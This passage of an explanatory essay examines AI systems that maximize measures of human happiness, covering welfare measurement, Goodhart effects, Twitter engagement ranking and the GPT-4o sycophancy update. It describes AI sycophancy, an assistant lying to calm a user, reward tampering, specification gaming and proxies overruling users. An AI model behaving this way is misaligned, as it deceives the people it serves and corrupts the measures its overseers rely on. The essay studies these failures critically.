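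Koralus thinks that AI will make life too complicated for people to manage without AI agents, but that agents steering them at scale would make it harder for them to learn from their own choices and one another's. Suppose all the drivers at Marta's depot choose their own pension plans. Some will choose badly, and the others will hear about it. If one model steers everyone into the same plan, there may be nobody on a different plan whose experience could show that the shared plan was a mistake. Koralus would prefer AI that asks people good questions and lets them draw their own conclusions.

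The argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) likewise argues that asking a chatbot personal questions about values may deprive people of practice in reaching their own judgments, but does not measure the effect. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. They had 746 people help to divide a budget among priorities for AI policy. Each person joined one discussion with AI agents directly and had an agent speak for them in another. People changed their own preferred budgets by 15.4 percentage points on average when they took part, and by 13.9 when an agent represented them. The gap is small, and a changed budget isn't necessarily a better one. The agents were supposed to argue for what people had told them, and even then one participant complained that "it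 felt like I had no agency in the discussion". The study didn't test what happens when an agent overrules the person it represents.

### Choosing a trustee

The objection is much weaker if Marta asks for a trustee. She might want one for technical questions such as water treatment, where she cares about the result but doesn't want to study the evidence, and keep a delegate for abortion or immigration. People already do something similar when they let an accountant handle their taxes but not choose their charities. *Positive Alignment* (2026) raises the question of whether individuals, communities, AI companies or democratic institutions have the standing to define a flourishing life. Consent partly answers this, since Marta decides which matters to hand over, but the company that trains the model still influences the scores.

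Marta could choose α herself, because how much the next few years should count depends on her own values. But the scores can matter as much as α. If the model had given a "no" on her pension bill a long-term score of 70 instead of 50, yes would win only for α below one third, rather than up to 0.6. She is unlikely to notice such a difference, and could hardly check the score if she did.

Marta should therefore see examples before she consents. The proxy could show her how it would have voted on the last 20 bills as her delegate and as her trustee, and explain any differences. In the MIT experiment, this would have mattered much more for a Republican than for a Democrat, because the same agreement would have changed far more of the Republican's votes. Marta would also need to know which role the proxy was in. According to *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026), language models put a patient's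 autonomy first when the prompt describes the decision as the patient's, and the patient's welfare first when the prompt describes it as the clinician's. A careless instruction could therefore turn Marta's delegate into a trustee without anyone choosing that.

Company votes might be a safer place to start than elections. In *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025) propose AI representatives for people who own shares through mutual funds. Fund managers usually cast these votes now, and when Vanguard piloted a choice of voting policies, only 2% of eligible investors took it up. The AI would learn an investor's views and eventually vote as she would with more time and knowledge, which is closer to her reflective preference than the welfare scores in the MIT experiment. It would tell her how it voted and why, and she could correct it. Investors who never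 vote have little influence to lose, though the researchers worry that people might stop paying attention altogether. Since so few investors made a choice in the pilot, most people would probably leave the AI on if a fund or government switched it on for everyone, and their silence would not show that they had agreed to it.

*Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) answers the charge of paternalism in a similar way, with modes that users select, short reasons whenever the model pushes back, and a right to override it. It acknowledges that opting in does not remove all paternalism. One difficulty is deciding when an override should take effect. If Marta can cancel her trustee's vote the moment she dislikes it, the trustee can overrule her only when she hasn't noticed the vote, but if she can't cancel it, she is bound by a choice she made before she knew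 what the bill would say. A delay could help with decisions that people tend to regret, such as cashing in a pension early, and Marta might agree in advance to wait a week. There is less reason to make her wait when the decision is a vote on a law, because she may have changed her mind after reading the bill.

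## Can happiness be stated as something a machine can measure?

GPT-4o scored the universal pension at 85 for Margaret Thompson, but nobody could say whether 85 was right because the score had no unit and there was nothing to compare it with. A system with a welfare objective would rank every outcome by numbers like this, so its developers need a number they can check. They have to use a proxy, which is a measurable quantity that they hope rises and falls with happiness.

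### Five candidate measures

Suppose Owen has given up his job to look after his father, who has dementia. Researchers could message him several times a day and ask how he feels at that moment. The total of his answers over a year is close to what a hedonist means by welfare. Owen sleeps badly and his days are repetitive, so his total would be low. It would leave out anything he values for reasons other than how it feels, such as keeping a promise to his father.

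They could instead ask Owen how satisfied he is with his life overall, from 0 to 10. *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) reports that Britain's Office for National Statistics asks hundreds of thousands of people questions like this. Owen might answer 8, because he wanted to keep his father at home and has managed it. This measure suits desire theories because he judges his life by what he wants from it, but he can judge only what he knows about.

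Economists turn such answers into well-being-adjusted life years, or WELLBYs. One WELLBY is one extra point of life satisfaction for one person for one year. If a respite service raised Owen from 8 to 9 for five years, it would produce five WELLBYs, as many as raising five people from 2 to 3 for one year. A government could compare a respite service with a new bus route by cost per WELLBY. The calculation keeps the weaknesses of life satisfaction as a measure and treats every step on the scale as the same size.

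Physiological signals, such as heart rate, stress hormones or brain activity, don't depend on what Owen says about himself. They would suit a hedonist who thinks pleasure and pain are states of the body. But a racing heart can mean fear or delight, and researchers learn which signals go with happiness by asking people how happy they are. Kaiser and Oswald point out that anyone who claims to have found happiness in the brain or the bloodstream has already assumed that people's reports mean something.

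Lists of flourishing correspond to objective list theories. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) describes a well-known list by Tyler VanderWeele with six domains: happiness and life satisfaction, health, meaning and purpose, character, relationships, and financial security. Owen would do well on meaning and badly on financial security. Other lists leave out money and include autonomy or achievement. Somebody has to choose the items and weight them, and Owen might disagree with those choices.

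Owen therefore scores low on mood and high on life satisfaction, and his flourishing score depends on how its components are weighted. An AI system that tried to raise his mood might recommend a care home for his father, while one that tried to raise his life satisfaction might help him carry on as he is.

### Pain at the time and pain in memory

Measures can conflict even over an experience that lasts a minute and a half. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 male students put a hand in painfully cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds in water at 14 °C. The long trial, which used the other hand, began the same way but continued for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which most students still found unpleasant. The order of the trials varied. When the researchers asked which trial the students would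 rather repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the long one.

The long trial contained all the pain of the short one, plus another 30 seconds of discomfort. The students used a dial to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14 throughout each trial. At 60 seconds the average rating was 8.4 in the short trial and 8.3 in the long one, where it then fell by about 2.65 points. If it fell steadily, it averaged about 7 over the last 30 seconds, so the extra time added about 30 × 7 = 210 point-seconds of discomfort. Anyone who wanted the smallest total would choose the short trial.

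Kahneman and colleagues think that people judge a past experience roughly by averaging its worst moment and its last. If the worst moment came at 60 seconds, this gives:

- short trial: (8.4 + 8.4)/2 = 8.4
- long trial: (8.3 + 5.7)/2 = 7.0

Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points at the end, 17 chose the long trial. Of the other 11, who had felt little or no relief, 5 chose it. On average the students knew which trial had lasted longer, but they still rated it as less uncomfortable overall. When the team repeated the experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial. In an earlier study of colonoscopies that lasted between 4 and 69 minutes, the length made no significant difference to how bad patients later said the procedure had been.

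Kahneman and colleagues call the students' choice a mistake, and doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would leave a hand in the water. This is convincing for cold water, where only the pain is at stake, but less so for a life. If Owen later looks back on these years as good ones, he may have forgotten how long the bad nights were, or he may be taking into account what they were for. The experiment shows that people remember total pain poorly, but it can't show that the total is what matters.

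### Contentment in bad conditions

People also get used to their circumstances. *Position*, the 2026 paper that proposes well-being modes for language models, mentions this as a reason to distrust short-term gains in well-being, which may not last. The economist Amartya Sen was concerned that someone who has been poor or oppressed for years may learn to want little and enjoy small mercies, so a satisfaction survey would understate what is wrong with her life. The philosopher Jon Elster compared such adaptive preferences to those of the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

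Suppose Asha, whose family never let her go to school, rates her life 7 out of 10. She may feel content. She may have stopped wanting an education because she had no hope of getting one. Or she may take 10 to mean the best life open to a woman in her village, while her brother uses the same number for something much better. Her rating is 7 in all three cases. If she is content, a hedonist would see little wrong. A desire theorist would have to decide whether a wish she gave up as hopeless still counts. An objective-list theorist would count her lack of education as a loss whatever she says.

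Discounting the contentment of deprived people would be risky, because it would let an outsider overrule anyone whose life looked meagre. A monk may own little because he has chosen to want less. Elster distinguished deliberate changes in desire like his from those that happen without the person noticing. One way to learn more about Asha would be to offer her a place at a school. If she took it eagerly, her earlier indifference was probably a poor guide to her interests. If she understood the offer and declined, it would be harder to say that she had only adapted to having no choice.

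### Which group is happier?

Even if people felt exactly what they reported and all used the scale in the same way, researchers could still have trouble comparing averages. Suppose a survey allows three answers: 1 for "not too happy", 2 for "pretty happy" and 3 for "very happy". Half of group A answer 1 and half answer 3, while everyone in group B answers 2. The answers give an order, but they don't show how far apart the three levels are. The averages depend on the values that a researcher assigns to them:

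| Values of answers 1, 2 and 3 | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0, 2, 3 | 1.5 | 2 |

All three sets of values keep the answers in the right order, but the first gives a tie between A and B, the second puts A ahead and the third puts B ahead.

New values can't always reverse a ranking. If B has more people at the top than A and fewer at the bottom, B comes out ahead whatever the values. But Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, show that the ranking may be insecure even then, because each answer covers a range of happiness. In an earlier draft, Bond and Lang (2016) give this example:

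| Answer | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Very happy | 20% | 28% |
| Pretty happy | 60% | 53% |
| Not too happy | 20% | 19% |

To estimate the averages, researchers often assume that happiness in each group follows a bell curve. If the range that counts as "pretty happy" is one unit wide, the curve for A has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.59, while the curve for B has a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.68. B has the higher mean but is also more spread out, so its unhappiest 13% are unhappier than the unhappiest 13% of A. A scale that gives enough weight to differences among very unhappy people will give A the higher average.

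Bond and Lang construct such a scale by replacing each level of happiness x with −e^(−cx), where a higher c stretches the bottom of the scale more. For a group with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

average on the new scale = −e^(−cμ + c²σ²/2)

With these figures, A overtakes B once c is above about 1.75. Each step down the original scale then counts e^1.75 times as much as the step above it, or nearly six times. The survey answers can't rule this out, though it may seem extreme. In general, when both groups follow bell curves, a transformation of this kind can reverse their ranking unless their spreads are exactly equal. Bond and Lang also reversed standard results in nine areas of happiness research, including the effects of marriage, children and disability. In the draft, they conclude that it is too early to rely heavily on such measures to guide policy.

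### How people use the scale

The best reply is that an imperfect measure can still be useful. *A Happy Probability* (2024) argues that researchers should ask how close the steps between people's answers are to equal, rather than whether they are exactly equal.

Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, point out that assigning new numbers to survey answers can reverse an effect only if the effect raises some people's happiness and lowers others'. In American surveys from 1973 to 2006, the shares of "very happy" and "not too happy" people both fell as national income per person grew. With the answers scored at equal intervals, average happiness fell slightly. The gap between the lower two answers would have to be 2.11 times the gap between the upper two to cancel this fall. A larger ratio would turn it into a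 rise, but no scoring would make the rise statistically significant. In German data, they found reversals impossible or implausible for almost every factor they studied.

Kaiser and Oswald used surveys from Britain, Germany and Australia to compare people's satisfaction scores with what they did next. People who were less satisfied with a home, partner or job were more likely to leave it within about a year, and the relationship was close to a straight line. In nine of 12 comparisons, a single satisfaction score predicted people's actions better than a set of economic and social facts did, though often only slightly. The scores clearly contain information, but the straight line shows that each step on the scale is an equal change in satisfaction only if the chance of leaving also rises evenly with unhappiness. Nobody has a separate measure of unhappiness to test that.

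In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) asked 1,127 British and American adults about the steps directly. Participants placed the numbers from 0 to 10 along a line to show how far apart they had taken them to be when rating their lives. A score of 0 means that all the gaps are equal, and 1 means that a single gap takes up the whole line. The average was 0.17 after checks and corrections for careless answers, while the random positions in which the numbers started scored about 0.3. The values 0, 1 and 3 in the example of groups A and B score 0.33 on the same measure, so people's scales seem to be uneven, but only about half as uneven as in that example.

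Kaiser and Lepinteur also recalculated more than 28,000 results from 73 papers on well-being. About 25% could change direction under some plausible scale, and about 60% could if only the order of the answers counted. Bond and Lang's stronger argument depends on differences in happiness among people who give the same answer, but Kaiser and Lepinteur found little evidence that these matter much in practice. When people rated their lives on both a stepped and a continuous scale, the results were nearly identical.

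This helps a researcher who wants to find out whether unemployment makes people unhappy. It is less useful for an AI system with a welfare objective, which has to compare how much unhappiness is caused by losing a job and by losing a thousand pounds. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that such trade-offs could change substantially under different plausible scales. A system choosing between job training and cash grants could therefore correctly estimate that both help, but fund the one that helps less.

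### The experience machine

Even a perfect scale of feelings would not settle whether feelings are all that matters, as hedonism claims. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted. Someone could float in a tank for the rest of her life and believe that she was making friends and writing a great novel. Nozick expected most people to refuse, because they want to do things, not just experience doing them. If he was right about what matters, hedonism is false. A life satisfaction survey would mislead as well, because the person in the tank might rate her life 10 out of 10 although she wanted to write a novel and hasn't written one.

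But people may refuse to enter Nozick's machine simply because they want to keep the life they have. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the scenario. In his version, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a stranger comes to your door, explains that your whole life has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged. People who mainly cared about reality should say yes, but many of the students in his study preferred to stay. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, argues that such decisions may be influenced by a dislike of risk and by status quo bias, a preference for keeping things as they are.

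Critics reply that unplugging would also mean losing one's family and friends, so people might stay plugged in because they are attached to them. Weijers (2014) tested a version designed to reduce such biases in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* and concluded that it gave no strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states matter. The thought experiment is therefore weaker than it first appears, but it still matters for anyone who would refuse the machine after considering these biases. Suppose Owen's father is frightened at night, but an AI assistant tells Owen that his father sleeps well. The lie would improve Owen's mood and life satisfaction, though he would probably object if he found out.

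### Training AI on well-being

Some researchers want to train or judge AI systems by well-being because the usual measure is whether users liked the last reply. *Position* proposes asking consenting users how they are doing days or weeks after a conversation. The questions would come from established scales of life satisfaction and flourishing, and would also cover regret and progress towards the user's goals. Developers would use the answers first to evaluate models, and later to train them if the answers proved reliable.

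Some evidence suggests that a reply's immediate appeal is a poor guide to its later effects on the user. Ruan and colleagues describe a study by Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), who assigned people to more or less flattering chatbots for three weeks. Those given the more flattering chatbots became less satisfied with meeting people in person and were more likely to return to the chatbot. A company that measured success by return visits would therefore have rated the more flattering chatbots higher.

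Ruan and colleagues have a broader plan. They would score physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being, using questionnaires together with records such as sickness absence and air quality. An AI system would then maximize:

R = αΠ + βF

Here Π is profit or another conventional goal, F is the weighted sum of the six scores, and α and β set the balance between them. A weighted sum lets a high score make up for a very low one. With equal weights, scores of 9 for money and 1 for relationships average 5, the same as 5 for each. Ruan and colleagues want safeguards against this, and they mention a benchmark that uses the geometric mean, which would be √(9 × 1) = 3 for the first pair and 5 for the second. But that benchmark rates models' answers, not their users' lives.

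Their "Return on Flourishing" divides the change in F by the cost of whatever was meant to improve it. As written, the formula only compares F before and after, so if Owen's life improved because his sister moved back to help, it would credit the improvement to his AI assistant. A fair test would also compare him with similar people who don't have the assistant. The records are ambiguous too, since more visits to mental-health services can mean that people are worse off or that help is easier to get. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has calibrated the weights and that their measure is not ready to serve as a reward function.

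The delay between a reply and its effect on someone's life would make training difficult even with a good measure. Owen might exchange 200 messages with an assistant in three months, while his father's health, his money and the weather also affect him. If he then says his life has gone from 6 to 7, nobody can tell which reply helped, or whether any did. Suppose one style of advice raises life satisfaction by 0.1 points on average, and people's answers have a standard deviation of 2. Researchers would need about 6,300 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

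They would also have to decide when to ask. If the assistant persuades Owen to use a day centre for his father, Owen may feel guilty for a month but be better rested for years. A follow-up after three weeks would count against good advice, and one after three years would come too late to train the model that gave the advice.

*Position* suggests ways to get an earlier signal. Developers could reward features of single replies that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty. They could also train a second model to predict later outcomes from part of a conversation, and reward the assistant according to the prediction. The assistant would then learn from a guess about how Owen will answer a questionnaire. If people who sound calm at the end of a conversation usually report better lives later, the second model may learn to give high scores whenever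 Owen sounds calm, even if the assistant calmed him with a lie about his father.

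## What goes wrong when a system maximizes a measure of happiness?

If an assistant earns high scores whenever Owen sounds calm, it can raise its scores without helping him. This is an example of the Goodhart effect, in which optimizing a stand-in measure weakens or reverses its link to the target, as when a mood rating stands in for happiness. The effect is named after Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that statistical patterns tend to break down when people use them for control.

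### Four ways for a measure to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms of the effect. The first, the regressional form, comes from ordinary error and affects every imperfect measure. Suppose an assistant scores many plans for Owen's week by how much it predicts each would help him, and each score equals the true benefit plus a random error. The plan with the highest score is probably a good one, but its score is probably too high. If benefits and errors follow bell curves with an average of zero and the same spread, a plan that scores 4 will on average bring a benefit of 2. The assistant should still choose the highest-scoring plan, so this form leads to disappointment more than harm.

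In the extremal form, optimization pushes the measure beyond the range where anyone has checked it. In ordinary lives, a better mood usually goes with a better life, but a man who reports 10 out of 10 every hour for a month may be manic or on drugs. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this form as harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because the relationship between the measure and the goal can change suddenly.

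The causal form arises when the measure is correlated with the target, but raising the measure does not itself improve the target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of informative answers, which tend to be both longer and better. Software that learns to treat length as a sign of quality will favour longer answers even when they are no more informative.

In the adversarial form, people with different aims exploit the measure. According to a story about colonial India that may not be true, officials offered a reward for dead cobras, so people began breeding cobras to collect it. If a government paid care companies according to their clients' happiness scores, the companies could turn away unhappy people or coach the rest on what to answer.

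The damage depends partly on how large the measure's errors can be. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that optimization is more likely to backfire when very large errors are not rare enough. Suppose an assistant has a million possible plans for Owen. The best is 10 points better than the worst, but a mistake adds 1,000 points to the score of one bad plan. If the assistant compares 100 plans chosen at random, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding that plan. If it has enough computing power to compare all million, it will always choose the bad plan. More computing power therefore makes the assistant worse for Owen, even though the measure is the same.

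### What happens to the things a measure leaves out

An error-free measure can also fail because it omits something people value. Suppose Owen has ten free hours a week and lets an assistant plan them. Each hour goes either to things that raise his measured mood, M, such as comedy and computer games, or to friendship, F, which nobody measures. His true welfare is √M + √F, so each extra hour of either kind adds less than the one before.

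| Hours for mood (M) | Hours for friendship (F) | True welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

At first the assistant helps Owen, because he had little time for fun. Anyone who checked on him when M reached 5 would find that both his mood and his welfare had risen, and would have good reason to let the assistant continue. After that, his welfare falls while his measured mood keeps rising. By the time M reaches 8, he has lost all the welfare he gained, and the last two hours lower it by more than a full point.

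*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this. In its model, people value several attributes of the world, and more of any one always makes them better off. Resources are limited, and increasing any attribute uses up more resources. Each attribute has a minimum value. An AI system optimizes a fixed objective that rewards some of the attributes and ignores at least one, until it can do no better.

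Their first result is that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute its objective ignores will be at its lowest value. If Owen still had an hour of friendship left, for example, the assistant could raise its score by giving part of that hour to comedy, so it would not yet have settled on a final state.

The second result concerns how bad the end can be. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that true welfare will eventually fall below any level one cares to name if two conditions hold:

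1. Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. This is typically true when everything people value has diminishing returns.
2. At least one of the ignored attributes can fall low enough.

Owen's example doesn't meet the second condition. His friendship can't fall below zero hours, so his welfare never drops below 3.16, though that is still the lowest he can get by dividing all ten hours between mood and friendship. But if he had started with two hours for mood, two for friendship and six wasted, his welfare would have been 2.83, and even the assistant's final plan would have been an improvement. The theorem therefore doesn't show that people always end up worse off than they began. For them to end up worse off, an ignored attribute has to matter a great deal and be able to fall a long way, as trust or physical safety might.

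Adding more measures doesn't remove the problem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a video site whose designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. If all four are equal, each can reach 5, for a total of 20. If the site optimizes the sum of any two, those two rise to about 7.07 each, the others fall to zero and the total is about 14.1.

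The theorem's most questionable assumption is that more of an ignored attribute always uses up resources. Friends often cheer people up, so an assistant that maximized Owen's mood would probably keep some friendship in his week. But it would have no reason to keep his Thursday visits to a friend with depression, which usually leave him sad but which he would never want to give up. The theorem also assumes that nobody revises the objective and that the system never stops at "good enough", both of which designers can change.

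### Engagement on Twitter

Social media companies have optimized a measure of behaviour for years. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested how well this served users of Twitter, now X. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by how likely a user was to engage with them, for instance by replying, sharing or lingering. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The participants then answered questions about all these tweets in random order.

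The table shows how much difference the algorithm made compared with showing people the most recent tweets. The differences are in standard deviations, which measure how much people's answers vary.

| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
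| Whether the reader wanted to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| The same, for political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. Yet people barely preferred the tweets it chose, and they liked the political tweets it chose less than the most recent ones. Time on the site was therefore a poor guide to what they said they wanted.

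The algorithm's tweets made readers slightly happier as well as angrier. A system that measured only happiness would have missed the anger and also chosen the engagement ranking.

Milli and colleagues then ranked the same tweets by whether each reader wanted to see more like them. This reduced anger and increased happiness. The new ranking was also less partisan, but almost entirely because it removed attacks on the reader's own side and tweets from the reader's political opponents. Attacks on those opponents stayed about as common. Stated preferences measured people's satisfaction better than engagement did, but they also left out contact with the other side, which many people value in a democracy.

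The study is limited because it covered about twenty tweets per person at one point in time, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram lasting up to three months found no significant effect of ranking on how people felt about their political opponents.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or prone to excessive agreement and flattery, which included encouraging users' anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April and described what went wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

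OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which are scores for qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like a reply. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, and OpenAI thinks that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

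The measures OpenAI used to check the model missed the same problem. Its standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update on the basis of the test results and the user trial. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

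OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not report retraining the model without the thumbs-up signal to see whether the flattery disappeared, so the episode doesn't prove that this one signal was responsible. But a product clearly can get worse in a way that users recognize within days, even while most of the company's measures improve.

### Do people approve of replies that harm them?

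Several studies suggest that users often rate harmful replies well, so training on their ratings may not remove those replies. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 language models with people who answered the same requests for advice. The models approved of what the user had done 49% more often than the people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time. In a case that The Decoder describes, someone asked whether it had been wrong to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable".

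Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people. In one of them, 800 people each described a quarrel from their own lives to a chatbot and discussed it for eight rounds. The researchers made the chatbot sycophantic for some and not for others. Those with the sycophantic version were afterwards 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. In the preprint of the study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that people rated the sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality.

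Nobody heard the other side of these quarrels, so some people may have been correct to feel more in the right. But the effect was larger, at 43% and 62%, in the two experiments where people imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be at fault. The researchers measured intentions immediately after a single exchange, so these experiments can't show how many friendships suffer. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people with more flattering chatbots grew less satisfied with meeting others in person, which suggests that the effects can last longer.

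Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar problems in 1.5 million real conversations with Claude. Two of the researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team searched for conversations that could lead users to believe false things, adopt value judgments that were not their own, or act against their own values. In one pattern, people repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and apparently sent Claude's messages word for word. Some later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

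Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. Training on such ratings would encourage the riskier replies. The finding is only a correlation, though. People who choose to rate a conversation may differ from those who don't, and Sharma and colleagues add that some users may really want to hand over their decisions.

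### Happiness, approval and use

None of these companies told a system to maximize happiness. Twitter optimized for use, and ChatGPT's thumbs-up signal measured approval. Suppose Owen's sister offers to take their father every other weekend, and Owen, who feels guilty about accepting, asks a chatbot whether he should refuse. A system that maximized use might keep him talking about his guilt until two in the morning. One that maximized approval might tell him that nobody knows his father's needs as well as he does. One that aimed for his happiness over the next year might tell him to accept, even if he closed the app in annoyance.

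The evidence about flattery is therefore not direct evidence against a happiness objective. If flattery makes Owen lonelier, a system that maximizes an accurate measure of his happiness would avoid it. *Position* cites a study by Luettgau and colleagues (2025) in which people readily took personal advice from chatbots but their well-being did not improve. A system that tracked well-being would at least detect the lack of improvement.

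But Owen's happiness a year later is hard to trace to any one reply, so even a company that sincerely wanted to make him happy would be tempted to train on approval or usage instead.

### Smiling faces and electrodes

In a 2002 book, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that future superintelligent systems should maximize human happiness. One version of the idea was to train a simple system to recognize signs of happiness, such as smiling faces, and then use what it had learned as the goal of a more powerful system. Yudkowsky objected that the easiest way for the powerful system to meet this goal might be to fill the universe with tiny smiley faces. Heylighen (2026) recounts the exchange in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* and reports Hibbard's reply that a system that confused happiness with smileys could hardly count as intelligent.

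This is an extreme example of the extremal Goodhart effect. In the training photographs, nearly every smile belongs to a person, and most of those people are fairly happy, so the system would never learn from the data why a microscopic smiley shouldn't count.

Hibbard's reply has some force, because developers could train a much better recognizer that rejected drawings, dolls and false smiles. But a perfect recognizer of smiles would still accept people whose faces were paralysed in a smile. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses this example to illustrate "perverse instantiation", in which a system satisfies the literal criterion of its goal in a way that violates its programmers' intentions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls much the same thing "specification gaming" and applies the term to current systems as well.

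Bostrom's next example, which is harder to dismiss, is a system that measures happiness itself instead of smiles. If its goal is to make people happy, it might implant electrodes in the parts of their brains that produce pleasure, which is called wireheading. In the 1950s the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send a current into certain parts of their own brains. Later researchers questioned whether such stimulation produces pleasure or only a craving for more. If it produces only craving, the electrodes could fail even to make people happy.

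Suppose, however, that the electrodes did produce intense and lasting pleasure. Unlike the smileys, which would make nobody happy and so fail on any theory of welfare, the electrodes would be a failure only if something besides pleasure matters. A consistent hedonist would have to say that the system had succeeded and that people were wrong to object. Most people would still object, just as Nozick expected them to refuse his experience machine. A better measure of pleasure could not prevent this outcome, because maximizing even a perfect measure would lead to it.

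Researchers also use "wireheading" to describe a system tampering with its own reward. Such a system could change Owen's recorded mood ratings to 10, which would give it the highest possible score without making him any happier.

### Wouldn't a capable system know what people meant?

A system clever enough to rewire people's brains would probably know that they didn't want it to, but that knowledge wouldn't necessarily stop it. A good tax lawyer, for example, knows what a legislature meant by a badly worded rule and uses that knowledge to find the loophole.

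The difference between knowing an intention and pursuing it can be put in numbers. Suppose a system chooses between two plans. The first, better care for Owen's father, would raise Owen's mood to 7. The second, an electrode, would raise it to 10. The system also predicts, correctly, that Owen would approve of the first plan with a probability of 0.95 and of the second with a probability of 0.01. It scores each plan by this rule:

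score = mood + w × probability of approval

If its designers told it to maximize mood alone, w is 0, so the electrode scores 10 and the care plan scores 7. The system would choose the electrode even if it were 99% sure that Owen would hate the idea. It would choose the care plan only if w were above about 3.2, and more intelligence would make its prediction more accurate without changing w. Raising w would also mean that the system could increase its score by persuading Owen to approve of the electrode.

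The general claim, which philosophers call the orthogonality thesis, is that a system can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal. Heylighen argues that it doesn't apply to language models, because they have no drives of their own, take their goals from users' requests, and absorb human values along with everything else they learn from human writing. He also argues that a system without such values would be unable to choose what to do in practice, because there are far too many possible actions in the real world for any computer to evaluate them all.

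His first point seriously weakens the story about smileys. Hibbard's system would have had a fixed recognizer as its goal, so nothing it learned later could have changed that goal. A language model told to "make Owen happy" interprets the words using everything it has learned about how people use them, and in practice it is much more likely to suggest a respite service than an electrode. The point about the number of possible actions is less convincing. OpenAI's training process arrived at flattery without evaluating every possible reply, because it only had to strengthen whatever earned better scores.

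Current models therefore provide good evidence that a system can interpret what people mean correctly, but mixed evidence that it will act accordingly. OpenAI had published a description of how its models should behave, the Model Spec, which explicitly discouraged sycophancy, yet training still produced a sycophantic model. Sharma and colleagues found a similar problem one step earlier in the process, in a preference model, which is software that scores replies during training. Developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but it sometimes gave a higher score to the reply with the greater risk of distorting someone's beliefs or choices.

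In both cases, the model may not have recognized that its reply was flattery. Researchers could test this by asking a model for advice on a user's quarrel, then showing it the reply in a separate conversation and asking whether it was honest or flattering. If the model usually identifies its own flattery, it has the relevant knowledge but doesn't act on it. If it doesn't, better understanding might solve part of the problem, as Hibbard hoped.

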